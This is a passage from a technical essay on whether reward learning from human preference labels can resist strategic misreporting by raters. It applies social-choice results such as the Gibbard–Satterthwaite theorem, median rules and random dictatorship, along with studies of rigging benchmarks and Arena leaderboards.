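The hardness may not arise in reward learning, because it depends on each manipulator submitting a ranking, and raters who label pairs can give labels that form a cycle. Suppose each member of a group labels every pair. They all mark D as the winner wherever it appears, and each label on another pair gives one win to one of D's rivals. The group then only has to distribute these wins so that no rival overtakes D, which standard network-flow algorithms can do efficiently. A developer could block this method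 by rejecting cyclical labels, but would also discard some honest ones.

Work on benchmarks also shows a difference between worst-case and actual difficulty. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treat a benchmark's tasks as voters and let a developer train a model on some of the tasks so that it comes first on them. Choosing the cheapest set of tasks is NP-hard under the Borda count. That result covers only the worst case, so they also measured how many tasks a developer would need in practice. On a suite of 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median model needed 22 tasks to top the ranking by mean win rate, which matches the Borda order when no models tie on a task, but only 13 to top the ranking by average score. The Borda order may be hard to manipulate here because a developer can only raise its own model, whereas a strategic rater can also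 push a rival to the bottom.

### Altered votes on model leaderboards

Public leaderboards for AI models also use Bradley–Terry scores, so they provide a test with real votes. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) took about 100,000 votes on 55 models from Arena, then called LMArena. For each model in turn, they added up to 10,000 strategic votes, about 10% of the total, without changing the original votes, and refitted the scores.

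Models rose by up to 20 places, and 23 of the 55 rose by more than 10. A simpler voting strategy moved models by at most 15 places but brought more of them into the top five. Rises of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 added votes, or under 2% of the total. Many of the added votes did not include the model being promoted, which confirms on real data that votes about one pair can change the order of another. Models just below a cluster of slightly stronger ones were the easiest to move.

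The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, as we would expect if a group needs a fixed share of the votes. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so 2% of them would be more than 100,000. Fleisig and colleagues did not try to change any live ranking, and their main results assume that the manipulator can tell which anonymous models are being compared.

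They also raised models' ranks by adding copies of other models and by choosing prompts that suited the favoured model. Both methods work when voters are honest, so they aren't evidence about misreporting. The same is true of the cloning that Hays and colleagues study.

### From leaderboards to reward models

None of these experiments trained a reward model on altered labels. They used the same pooled fit as reward learning, but a large change in rank can reflect a small change in score. Hays and colleagues report that the model ranked first on Arena beat the one ranked 20th in only 58% of comparisons, a difference of about 0.32 in Bradley–Terry score. If two responses differed by this much and the starting model was equally likely to give either, weak optimisation in policy training (β = 1) would make the higher-scoring response 1.4 times as likely as the other, and strong optimisation (β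 = 5) would make it about 5 times as likely.

Reward-learning datasets also tend to have far fewer votes per comparison. A pair of models on Arena typically has tens to hundreds of votes, according to Hays and colleagues, whereas a pair of responses in a reward-learning dataset may have a single label, so one rater can decide the recorded result for that pair. But because prompts share features, her label is combined with every other label that bears on the same features. If she wants the system to be warmer in general, she is in much the same position as one voter on a large leaderboard.

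A rater may have far more influence over a narrow subject than over the reward model as a whole. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, 200 of them about one medical condition, and a group of raters supplies 20 of those 200. The group has given 0.02% of all the labels but 10% of the labels on that condition. The 10% figure is the better guide to the group's influence if the reward model has features that respond mainly to this subject, and the 0.02% figure is better if the model scores medical answers by the same general features as everything else.

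## The assumption that raters may hold any preferences

The proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem depends on the assumption that raters may hold any ranking. If some rankings can never occur, a truthful rule without a dictator may exist.

One-hot features allow every ranking, but a linear reward on few features allows far fewer. With two features, a rater's weights are a point in the plane. For each pair of responses, a line through the origin separates the raters who prefer one from those who prefer the other. Ten responses make 45 pairs, and 45 such lines cut the plane into at most 90 sectors. Raters in the same sector rank all ten responses the same way, so at most 90 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings can occur. More generally, Ge and colleagues report that for a fixed number of features, the number of rankings grows only as a power of the number of responses.

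Ruling out some rankings isn't enough by itself to avoid the theorem. With as few as two features, the theorem still applies to any three responses that don't lie on a straight line. Whether a truthful rule exists depends on which rankings are ruled out and which outcomes the policy can produce.

### Single-peaked preferences and the median

Suppose answers differ only in length. Each rater has an ideal length and likes an answer less the further it is from that ideal in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. A rater may mind extra length less than missing length, so someone whose ideal is 200 words may prefer 600 words to 150. But all raters' preferences must be single-peaked along the same ordering of the options, here from short to long.

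Suppose five raters want responses of 100, 150, 200, 400 and 900 words. If the developer uses the mean of the lengths they report, honest reports produce 350 words. The rater who wants 900 can report 3,650 instead, which brings the mean to exactly 900. *Truthful Univariate Estimators* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2016) studies the same problem in statistics, where people supply data points and want the estimate to land close to their own value. They can manipulate the sample mean by misreporting, but not the sample median.

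The median of the five ideals is 200 words. If the rater who wants 900 reports anything above 200, the median stays at 200. If she reports a number between 150 and 200, that number becomes the median, and if she goes below 150, the median is 150. Her option set therefore runs from 150 to 200, and an honest report gets her 200, the length in that range closest to her ideal. Each rater's option set is always the interval between two of the other reports, and an honest report gets her either her ideal, if it lies in the interval, or the end closest to it.

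With single-peaked preferences, the two-rater proof of the theorem fails for the median rule at the step that rules out partial control. For example, suppose the options are a short answer A, a medium one B and a long one C, and the rule returns the median of Ana's favourite, Ben's favourite and B. If Ana reports A, Ben can get A or B but never C. The proof excludes this by supposing that Ana ranks A first, C second and B last, in which case she could gain by lying. But when preferences are single-peaked, nobody whose favourite is A prefers C to B, so no rater has that ranking.

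The fixed vote for B in this rule is one case of a general construction. In *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* (1980), the economist Hervé Moulin considered rules that use only the raters' ideal points and treat all raters alike. He proved that such a rule is strategyproof exactly when it picks the median of the reported ideals and some fixed points that the designer chooses in advance. The designer can use the fixed points to favour short answers, for example, but not to give weight to how strongly raters feel.

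A single rater whose preferences have two peaks can break the guarantee. Suppose the rater who wants 900 words would settle for a very short answer but thinks medium ones combine the faults of long and short ones. Her report can only move the result between 150 and 200 words. She prefers 150, so she does better by reporting a short ideal than by reporting 900.

### When the achievable averages form a box

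Linear rewards produce a simple kind of single-peakedness. A rater always wants more warmth if their weight on it is positive and less if it is negative. If warmth is the only feature, every rater's ideal is at one end of the scale, so taking the median amounts to a majority vote between the two ends.

With several features, it matters how they can be combined. The responses that a policy π gives have average features z(π). Because rewards are linear, rater i's utility is ⟨θ_i, z(π)⟩, so she values two policies equally if they have the same averages. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the averages the developer can achieve form a box, meaning that each feature has a lowest and a highest possible average and every combination within those limits is possible.

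In one example, the averages of two features, warmth and detail, can each be anything from −1 to 1. Three raters give these features weights of (3, 1), (−1, 2) and (−1, −4). A linear reward is highest at a corner of the square of possible averages, so we need to compare only the four corners.

| Warmth, detail | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | 1 | −5 | 0 |
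| (1, −1) | 2 | −3 | 3 | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | −2 | 3 | −3 | −2 |
| (−1, −1) | −4 | −1 | 5 | 0 |

If the developer adds up the weights, the sum is (1, −1), so the policy is as warm as possible and gives as little detail as possible. This corner has the highest total utility but is the worst one for rater 2. If she reports (−3, 4) instead, the sum becomes (−1, 1), the policy moves to the opposite corner, and her utility rises from −3 to 3.

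Now suppose the developer takes the median of the weights in each dimension. For warmth the weights are 3, −1 and −1, with a median of −1. For detail they are 1, 2 and −4, with a median of 1. The policy goes to (−1, 1), and no rater can gain by lying. Only the sign of the median matters in each dimension. If it matches the sign of a rater's own weight, she already has what she wants. If it doesn't, a majority is against her, and she can't change the result by reporting a different weight. She also can't concede one feature in exchange for another, because the developer can set each feature independently within the box.

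The median secures truthful reports in this case, but it selects the corner with the lowest total, the same one that rater 2 obtained by lying when the developer added up the weights. Training on any single rater's weights would have done at least as well, because rater 1's favourite corner has a total of 0, rater 2's has −2 and rater 3's has 0.

A developer who keeps adding up weights may not do better. Suppose the developer limits each reported weight to between −5 and 5. On a box, every rater then does best to report 5 or −5 on each feature, whatever the others do. The sums are −5 for warmth and 5 for detail, so the policy again goes to (−1, 1). Summation gives the same result as the median when all raters exaggerate to the limit.

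The developer has to take the median separately in each dimension. A common alternative in secure machine learning is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) shows that this alternative isn't even approximately strategyproof, but proves a weaker guarantee for large numbers of users.

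### When the boundary is curved

If the possible policies form a disc of radius 1 instead of a box, the policy with the highest warmth has zero detail. Suppose three raters have weights of (1, 0), (1, 1) and (4, 1) for warmth and detail. The medians are 1 and 1, and the best point on the disc for those weights is (0.71, 0.71). The rater with weights of (1, 0) cares only about warmth and gets 0.71. If she reports (4, 0), the median for warmth rises to 4, the policy moves to (0.97, 0.24), and she gets 0.97. Her lie would have changed nothing on the box, because the medians keep the same signs. It works on the disc because more warmth there means less detail, so the best policy also depends on the sizes of the medians.

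If the policy has to be on the edge of the disc, no other way of combining the reports would solve this without a dictator. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Strategy-proof choice on strictly convex frontiers*, prove this result in two or more dimensions for any strictly convex body, meaning a solid shape with no straight stretch on its boundary. Each rater reports a direction and values an outcome by how far it lies in that direction, which is a linear reward with the weight vector scaled to length one. If a strategyproof rule must choose a point on the boundary, and chooses the raters' shared favourite whenever they all agree, then it always chooses the same rater's favourite.

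Linear preferences are a small part of the possible preferences over a disc, so the restriction to linear rewards doesn't help here. Chen and Wang also don't require the rule to be continuous, or to treat raters or outcomes alike. They answer a question that Chatterjee and colleagues left open in 2015 about placing a public facility on a sphere. The proof dates from September 2026, so other mathematicians have had little time to check it.

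The argument resembles the two-rater proof for rankings. Chen and Wang consider the set of outcomes one rater can bring about while the other's report stays fixed. They show geometrically that this set is either the other rater's favourite alone or the whole boundary, and that the rule can't switch between these two cases. On a box, a rater can control one feature and not another, but a curved boundary rules out this kind of partial control.

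The theorem fails in one dimension because the boundary of an interval is its two endpoints, and a vote between two outcomes needs no dictator. It also fails if the rule may choose points inside the body, because averaging the raters' favourite outcomes is then truthful.

The restriction to the boundary is natural in reward learning, because a policy that maximises a single linear reward lies on the boundary of the set of achievable averages unless all the weights are zero. If that set is a strictly convex body, a developer who combines everyone's labels into one linear reward and maximises it must choose among a dictatorship, a procedure that raters can manipulate, and a procedure that sometimes overrides unanimous raters.

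### Pessimistic Median of MLEs

On a box, the median is exactly truthful if the developer knows the weights that raters report. In practice the developer has to estimate them from labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an algorithm for this, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate. With k raters who each label n pairs, and d features, it works as follows:

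1. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to each rater's labels separately, which gives an estimate of her weights.
2. Draw a confidence region around each estimate, large enough that all k regions contain the reported weights with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. Pick one set of weights from each region and take the median in each dimension. Do this for every possible choice, and keep all the resulting medians.
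4. Score each policy by its average reward under whichever of these medians is worst for it.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The last two steps are the pessimistic part. Suppose warmth is the only feature and the possible medians run from −0.1 to 0.3. A warm policy scores badly if the true median is −0.1, and a cold one scores badly if it is 0.3, so the algorithm keeps average warmth at 0, where neither median can lower the score. If the possible medians run from 0.1 to 0.5, a warmer policy is better under all of them, so the algorithm makes the policy as warm as it can.

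Estimation error gives raters a small reason to lie. Suppose a rater puts a weight of 0.1 on warmth and labels 100 pairs that differ by 1 in warmth. If she labels honestly, she has about a 52.5% chance of marking the warmer response in each pair. There is a 27% chance that she marks it in fewer than half the pairs, which gives her estimated weight the wrong sign. She can practically eliminate this risk by labelling as if her weight were 2. But wrong signs are most likely for the raters who care least about warmth, and they have little to gain by exaggerating. If her sign decides the median and the developer uses the estimates directly, she loses 0.2 when the sign is wrong, so exaggerating gains her only about 0.05 on average.

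Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the gain from any misreport, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

c · κ_i · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where c is a constant. The algorithm is therefore ε-strategyproof, with an ε that shrinks as each rater labels more pairs. To halve it, the developer needs four times as many labels from each rater.

The factor κ_i measures how well rater i's pairs cover the features:

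κ_i = max over policies π of √( z(π)ᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ z(π) )

Here Σ_i is the average of x xᵀ over her pairs, and x is the difference between the features of the two responses in a pair. If the two responses in each of her pairs hardly differ in some feature, her labels provide little information about her weight on it, and κ_i is large.

Suppose the averages form the box from before and each pair differs by 1 in either warmth or detail. If half the pairs differ in warmth and half in detail, κ_i is 2. If only 1% differ in detail, κ_i is about 10, and the developer needs 25 times as many labels for the same guarantee. The rater can't affect κ_i, because it depends on the pairs the developer shows her and not on her answers.

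The maximum runs over all policies. When developers learn from data from honest raters, they usually need good coverage of only the best policy. But a strategic rater might steer training towards a very different policy, so the data must be informative about that one too.

The constant c can be large because it includes the factor 2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB), where LB is the highest reward that a rater within the model's limits could attach to a response. This factor is about 5 if LB is 1 and about 150 if LB is 5. Raters with strong preferences almost always give the same label, so their labels reveal little about exactly how strong those preferences are. Even with LB = 1, two features and evenly spread pairs, each rater would have to label about 2 million pairs to bring the bound down to 0.01, if we ignore the logarithm and set the rest of the constant to 1. Actual gains could be much smaller than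 this worst-case bound, but the bound is too loose to reassure a developer with a few thousand labels per rater.

### Whether the policy approaches the highest welfare

If all raters are honest, Kleine Buening and colleagues state that social welfare falls short of the optimum by at most

c · √(d log(k/δ) / k) + c · k · κ* · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where κ* measures only how well the raters' pairs cover the best policy. They argue that the same bound holds if raters follow any weakly dominant strategy. Such a strategy may exaggerate a weight but never reverses its sign, and exaggeration only makes it easier for the algorithm to get the sign right.

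The term with n covers estimation errors and contains a factor of k, so a developer with ten times as many raters would need a hundred times as many labels from each to keep the term constant. The factor of k may be an artefact of the proof, which adds up the effects of all k errors. If each rater's estimated weight on a feature is off by at most 0.1, the median weight is too, however many raters there are.

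The part that shrinks as the developer adds raters is more doubtful. It is meant to cover the difference between the median of the raters' weights, which the algorithm uses, and their average, which determines welfare. According to a lemma in an early version, this difference approaches zero as the number of raters grows. That is true if the weights are distributed symmetrically, but not in general.

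Suppose 40% of the population put a weight of 2 on warmth and 60% put a weight of −1 on it. The average weight is 0.2, but with many raters the median is almost certain to be −1. The algorithm therefore makes the policy as cold as possible, which gives a social welfare of −0.2, whereas the warmest policy would give 0.2. Adding more raters and labels makes this result more certain.

The lemma's proof requires that well under half of raters have weights at least some distance t from the mean on one side. In the example, 60% of raters have weights 1.2 below the mean. In the abstract of the published version, Kleine Buening and colleagues still claim that the algorithm converges to the optimal policy, given suitable coverage. On a box, this is true only if the population meets some further condition.

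On a box, the best corner depends only on the signs of the weights, so the mean and the median lead to the same corner if their signs match on every feature, even if their values differ. If a feature ranges from −1 to 1, its mean weight is m and its median weight has the opposite sign, using the median loses 2|m| of welfare on that feature. In the three-rater case, the mean weights are 1/3 and −1/3 and both medians have the opposite sign, so the total loss is 4/3, the difference in average utility between the best corner and the worst.

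The mean and median of any distribution differ by at most one standard deviation, so if they have opposite signs, |m| can't exceed the standard deviation of the raters' weights. This limits the loss, so a developer loses little on features where raters roughly agree.

The harmful kind of skew is easy to imagine, however. In the Pell Grant example, the median customer puts a weight of −0.2 on seeing the information, but the average weight is 0.64 because a minority want it badly. Using the median therefore leaves the information out, whereas the pooled fit was likely to include it when customers sampled their labels honestly. The median removes the incentive to exaggerate by ignoring how strongly customers feel, so it ignores this even when nobody exaggerates.

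### How plausible a box is for language models

The averages can reach the corner with the most warmth and the most detail only if every prompt has a single response that is both the warmest and the most detailed available, and the policy always gives that response. The same goes for the other corners, including the one with the least of everything. If 15 features can all vary on one prompt, that prompt needs 2^15 = 32,768 responses, one for each combination of extremes.

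Wojtowicz and colleagues describe real language-model responses with 15 interpretable features but don't claim that 15 are enough. A model can write a great many responses, but some combinations of features are impossible, since no answer is both the shortest and the most detailed. Even the example of how to manipulate separately fitted rewards doesn't have responses that form a complete box. Its two responses have features of (1/2, 1/2) and (3/4, 0), and there is no third response at (3/4, 1/2).

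A box can also arise from many prompts if the responses to each prompt differ in only one respect. In the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, each query offers the system two responses, and the achievable averages form a zonotope, a shape made by adding up line segments, one for each query. Each segment points along the difference between the query's two responses, so the zonotope is a box whose sides line up with the features only if the two responses to every query differ in a single feature.

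A slanted box would also work, since the developer could define new features along its sides. This is possible as long as the segments point in no more different directions than there are features. With two features and three different directions, the shape is a hexagon, which no choice of features can turn into a box.

Adding features can stop the median from being truthful. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that a linear reward can represent a preference that isn't linear in some attribute if the developer adds suitable features. For example, a rater with an ideal length has a linear reward if the features include both length and length squared. But the averages of those two features can't vary independently. If length runs from 0 to 1 and averages 1/2, the average of its square has to be between 1/4 and 1/2. The possible pairs of averages therefore no longer form a box, which is the shape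 that made the median truthful.

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model causes a further problem, even on a perfect box. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that training maximises the pessimistic reward without such a penalty. With the penalty, a larger reward moves the policy further, so the size of the median matters again. Suppose three raters put weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 3 on warmth, and the starting model is equally likely to give a response with warmth 1 or one with warmth −1. With β = 1, the median of 0.5 leads to the warm response 73% of the time. If the middle rater reports 3 instead, this rises to 99.8%, which she prefers. The developer can prevent this by using only the sign of each median.

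A strict limit on drift from the starting model changes the shape of the set of achievable averages. Suppose half the prompts let the policy vary warmth and the other half let it vary detail, so that without a limit the averages would form a box from −1 to 1 in each direction. The starting model chooses each response half the time, and the developer limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far a policy has moved, to 0.1. The achievable averages then form almost exactly a disc with a radius of 0.6. This set is strictly convex, because mixing two policies at the limit gives one inside it. If the developer always chooses a policy at the limit, Chen and Wang's theorem applies, even though the underlying responses form a box.

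A developer can still create a box by excluding part of the achievable set. A disc of radius 1 contains a square with corners at (±0.71, ±0.71). If the policy is restricted to those corners and a majority settles each feature, no rater can gain by lying. The procedure is no longer unanimous, because raters who all care only about warmth would want (1, 0) but can get at most 0.71 warmth. The best such square or box depends on the features, and with many features it may be much smaller than the set around it.

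### Rules whose output is a ranking

Preferences over outcomes can also be limited when the outcome is a whole ranking. Suppose the developer wants to rank all the responses, and each rater prefers results closer to her own ranking. Three responses have six possible rankings, so if raters could have any preferences over those six outcomes, the theorem would require a dictator. But a rater who wants the ranking A, B, C presumably doesn't prefer C, B, A to B, A, C.

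*Strategy-Proof Preference Aggregation* (Bossert and Sprumont, 2014) defines a gain cautiously. A ranking lies between two others if it agrees with them on every pair they order the same way. A rule is strategyproof in this sense if no rater can misreport to move the result to a different ranking that lies between the original result and her true ranking. Such a move would make the result agree with her on more pairs while keeping every agreement it already had.

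The Condorcet–Kemeny method passes this test. It measures the distance between two rankings by the number of pairs they order differently, and selects the ranking with the smallest total distance to the raters' rankings. Suppose the result is R when a rater reports honestly, and she would like to move it to R′, which lies between R and her own ranking. If R and R′ differ on g pairs, R′ is g pairs closer to her ranking. Since the method selected R, R′ must be at least g pairs further from the other raters' rankings in total. A false report can't favour R′ over R by more than g pairs, because R and R′ differ on only g pairs. At most, R and R′ will tie, and only if they also tied under her honest report, so a fixed tie-breaking order selects R again.

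The pooled fit fails even this lenient test. In the example with five raters and four responses, the fifth rater's two false labels changed the fitted order from A, B, C, D to B, A, C, D, which is her own ranking. Under the Condorcet–Kemeny method, the result is A, B, C, D with or without the false labels.

The argument for the Condorcet–Kemeny method does not depend on all rankings being available. A developer can therefore restrict the method to rankings that a linear reward can produce, and the guarantee still holds. Finding the closest ranking is computationally hard in general when there are many responses, but with ten responses and two features, a linear reward can produce at most 90 rankings to check.

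The guarantee is too weak for most of reward learning because it assumes that raters care about the whole ranking. If the developer uses only the top response, a rater may accept a worse order among the others to get her favourite to the top, but under the definition this isn't a gain. Choosing the top response from a Condorcet–Kemeny ranking is a deterministic rule with no dictator. If there are three or more responses and raters may rank them in any order, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem therefore applies, and the rule can be manipulated.

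## The assumption that one outcome is chosen without chance

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't cover rules that return a lottery, meaning a probability for each response. A rule that always returns the top response meets the theorem's assumption, but most trained policies sample their responses, so the raters' labels determine a lottery.

We can't tell from a ranking alone how a rater compares lotteries. Someone who ranks A over B over C may prefer B for certain to a coin toss between A and C, or the other way round, depending on how much they value B relative to A and C. Gibbard assumed in his 1977 paper that raters maximise expected utility. He counted a rule as strategyproof only if an honest report gives the rater at least as much expected utility as any other report, for every utility function that fits their ranking.

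### Unilateral rules and duples

Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a mixture of simpler rules, each either unilateral or a duple. A unilateral rule's result depends on only one rater's report, and a duple can return only one of two fixed responses. The developer could run the mixture by drawing one of the simpler rules with fixed probabilities and applying it to the rankings. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) restates the theorem formally, and *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) adds that the simpler rules are themselves strategyproof.

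A dictatorship is unilateral, and so is a rule that tosses a coin between one rater's top two responses. She can't gain by misreporting, because a false report can only replace those responses with ones she likes less. A majority vote between A and B is a duple. Gibbard's scheme, which draws two alternatives at random and chooses between them by majority vote, is a mixture of duples.

Most of these rules fail if we also require unanimity, meaning that a favourite shared by all raters is returned for certain. A mixture meets this requirement only if every rule in it does. A duple confined to A and B fails because it never returns C, even when C is everyone's favourite. A unilateral rule uses only one rater's ranking, so its result does not depend on whether the others agree with her, and it must always return her favourite. This leaves only random dictatorship, in which the developer draws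 a rater with fixed probabilities and serves her favourite.

If every rater has the same chance of being the dictator, all raters have equal power, which is a clear improvement on an ordinary dictatorship. But *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) points out that random dictatorships have a large variance and miss good compromises. If a hundred raters each have a different favourite but share the same second choice, a random dictatorship never chooses that second choice.

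A developer who gives up unanimity can sometimes achieve higher social welfare than random dictatorship does. Suppose again that the five raters whose result changed with two false labels value their first to fourth choices at 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Random dictatorship achieves 75% of the highest possible social welfare on average. Serving each response with a probability proportional to its number of pairwise wins achieves 79%. This rule is also strategyproof, because it is equivalent to drawing a pair of responses and a rater at random and serving whichever response in the pair the rater prefers. However, if all five raters ranked the responses A, B, C, D, they would get A only half the time.

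Which kind of rule is better depends on the developer's aim. *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* compares two aims. If the developer wants to serve a response that many raters rank first, the best strategyproof rules draw a dictator at random, but if the developer wants to avoid responses that many rank last, the best ones hold majority votes between two responses.

### Ties and sets of winners

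Gibbard's theorem for lotteries assumes strict rankings, but raters may well be indifferent between similar responses. If the rater we draw has several favourites, the natural solution is to draw a second rater to choose among them, then a third if ties remain. Suppose four raters have these preferences:

- Rater 1: A and C tied, then B, then D
- Rater 2: B and D tied, then A, then C
- Rater 3: A and D tied, then B, then C
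- Rater 4: B and C tied, then A, then D

Drawing the raters in a random order gives A and B a chance of 1/3 each and C and D a chance of 1/6 each. Every rater gets a joint favourite half the time and her last choice a sixth of the time. A coin toss between A and B would also give every rater a joint favourite half the time, but never her last choice. Drawing the raters in a random order is therefore inefficient, although it is strategyproof. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no other way of handling ties keeps random dictatorship both strategyproof and efficient.

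In 2000, John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz published a theorem about rules that return a set of winners and leave the choice within the set open. It applies when there are at least three responses and each can win alone. An optimist judges a set by its best member and a pessimist by its worst. If neither kind of rater can gain by misreporting, there is a rater whose favourite is always in the set. This is much weaker than dictatorship, because every rater can have this power at once, for instance if the rule returns everybody's favourites.

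The extra freedom is lost if the rule returns lotteries over sets and raters judge a set by the utility they expect from it. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) proves that, under these conditions, a strategyproof and unanimous rule puts no probability on sets with more than one member, so it is again a random dictatorship.

### The 1/k bound for policies that use chance

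Kleine Buening and colleagues claim that their worst-case bound of 1/k also holds for policies that use chance. An early version of their proof uses k raters with k different favourites. Each rater ranks the same response, B, second, values it almost as much as their favourite, and places almost no value on anything else. Serving B gives social welfare of nearly 1, while any other response gives about 1/k at most.

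According to the next step of the proof, Gibbard's theorem allows only mixtures of dictatorships and duples. A dictatorship never selects B, and a mixture of duples rarely does if B is one of many responses that could have been the shared second choice, because the duples can't favour them all. Welfare is about 1/k in either case.

But Gibbard's theorem allows mixtures of duples and unilateral rules, and not all unilateral rules are dictatorships. If the developer picks a rater at random and tosses a coin to choose between her top two responses, the system serves B half the time. With k raters, social welfare is then about 1/2 + 1/(2k). This is 0.6 with five raters, three times the bound, and 0.505 with a hundred raters, about fifty times the bound.

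We can repair this by placing the shared compromise, B, lower in the rankings. Each rater now has r − 1 favourites that nobody else values, all worth nearly 1 to her, and ranks B in place r. If a unilateral rule treats all responses alike, it can't give a rater's r-th choice a higher chance than any response she ranks above it, or she would gain by swapping the two in her report, so B's chance is at most 1/r. If the rule favours some responses, we can shuffle the responses' roles in the example. Averaged over all shuffles, the rule treats responses alike, so in at least one shuffle it does no better than the rule just considered. Duples don't help, since a randomly chosen pair is unlikely to include B.

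Social welfare is then at most about 1/k + 1/r, which is about 0.21 with five raters and r = 100. The bound of 1/k therefore still holds for rules that use only rankings, but this example needs 496 responses.

This kind of worst case requires many responses. If no response has negative value for anyone, serving one of m responses at random achieves at least 1/m of the best social welfare, and it is strategyproof because it ignores the labels. With four responses and a hundred raters, this procedure guarantees 25% of the best welfare, whereas a deterministic learner can't guarantee more than 1%.

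*Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2014) therefore states its bounds in terms of m, the number of responses. It scales each rater's utilities to run from 0 to 1. One of its strategyproof rules, which uses only rankings and chance, guarantees a share of the maximum welfare on the order of m^(−3/4). With enough raters, no such rule can guarantee more than the order of m^(−2/3). For 10,000 responses, ignoring constants, these shares are about 1/1,000 and 1/460. Both are better than the 1/10,000 from a random choice, but they are still weak guarantees for the developer of a language model.

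The proof has another gap, which the repair doesn't close. A reward learner can use the strength of raters' preferences, but the reduction to voting assigns only one utility function to each ranking. Suppose the learner lets rater 1 choose between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. This learner is strategyproof because she picks the option she prefers. In the reduction with three responses, the ranking A, B, C is assigned utilities of 1, 0.99 and 0, so the voting rule returns B. A rater with the same ranking who values B at only 0.1 would prefer the coin toss, and she can get it by reporting A, C, B. The voting rule is therefore not strategyproof in Gibbard's sense, although the learner is, so his 1977 theorem doesn't apply to the voting rule.

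Deterministic policies don't have this problem, because a ranking is enough to determine which of two responses a rater prefers. For policies that use chance, Wojtowicz and colleagues note that nobody has yet found an explicit description of all the strategyproof rules for raters who maximise expected utility. This argument doesn't prove that 1/k also limits learners that use strength of preference.

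### Systems that choose between two responses

Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty because every query in their model offers exactly two responses. Write α_z for the difference between their features on query z. A model with weights θ picks the first response with probability σ(⟨α_z, θ⟩), as in the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers define the model's impact as

ψ(θ) = E_z[ α_z · (σ(⟨α_z, θ⟩) − 1/2) ]

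The impact is a vector with one number per feature. It measures how far the model moves the average features of the chosen responses from what coin tosses would produce. For example, suppose the two responses differ only by 1 point of warmth in half the queries and only by 1 point of detail in the rest. A model that picks the warmer response 80% of the time and ignores detail has an impact of (0.15, 0).

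With linear rewards, rater n's gain over coin tossing is ⟨θ_n, ψ⟩. A rater with weights (3, 1) gains 0.45 from this model. Two models with the same impact are equally good for every rater, even if they answer individual queries differently.

This makes it easy to construct strategyproof rules. Each rater has one vote on each query, and it goes to the response her reported weights favour. The developer can turn the votes into probabilities by any method, as long as an extra vote for a response never lowers its probability and a response that gets every vote has probability one. A rater's utility is a sum over queries, and an honest vote maximises every term, so she can't gain by misreporting.

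When the developer had to choose one response from separate votes on each pair, a rater could gain by creating a cycle. Here the system never has to choose from more than two responses, so a cycle does no harm. Majority voting on each query also respects unanimity without being a random dictatorship. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule out this combination, because utilities that add up across queries can't produce every possible ranking of whole policies.

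### Random dictatorship in a single model

If the chance of each response equals the share of raters who vote for it, the rule is a random dictatorship. Drawing one rater and deploying her ideal model gives everyone the same expected utility as drawing a new rater for every query.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can replace a separate model for each rater. If three of five raters prefer the warmer response on every query, and the difference in warmth is always 1, a single model with a weight of about 0.41 on warmth picks the warmer response 60% of the time. With more features, the single model may not match the vote shares on each query, but it has the same impact and therefore the same value to every rater. The exception is an impact on the edge of the achievable set, for instance when all raters agree on every query. Matching it exactly would require infinite weights,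 so a real model can only come close.

The votes don't record how strong each preference is, which can lead to poor outcomes. On the earlier box of warmth and detail, three raters had weights of (3, 1), (−1, 2) and (−1, −4). The best policy gives them an average utility of 0.67, while random dictatorship gives −0.22, which is worse than tossing coins. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, with at least two dimensions and more than one rater who counts towards welfare, any random dictatorship's share of the best possible welfare can be arbitrarily close to zero for some set of preferences. This typically happens when a small group has a strong preference and a large majority has a weak preference the other way.

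The earlier guarantee of 1/k doesn't apply here because raters may differ in how much they have at stake and Wojtowicz and colleagues set the zero point at coin tossing.

They also estimated the loss on four datasets of real choices. They fitted weights to each participant's choices, assumed the deployed system would face the same pairs, and compared a uniform random dictatorship with the best possible policy. The majority margin in the table is the average difference between the two sides' shares of the vote, so 0.66 means an average split of 83% to 17%. The last column gives the share of a participant's held-out choices that her fitted weights predicted.

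| Dataset | What participants chose between | Majority margin | Welfare lost | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney Allocation | Patients who need a kidney | 0.66 | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Community Alignment | Language-model responses | 0.60 | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| 412 Food Rescue | Recipients of donated food | 0.52 | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | Groups to save in trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% | 60.1% |

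The loss is smaller where participants agree more. This fits Wojtowicz and colleagues' proof that the loss can't exceed a multiple of the average distance between the raters' weights and their mean. In the kidney and food datasets, people mostly agreed on whether each feature should count for or against an option, but differed on how much it should count.

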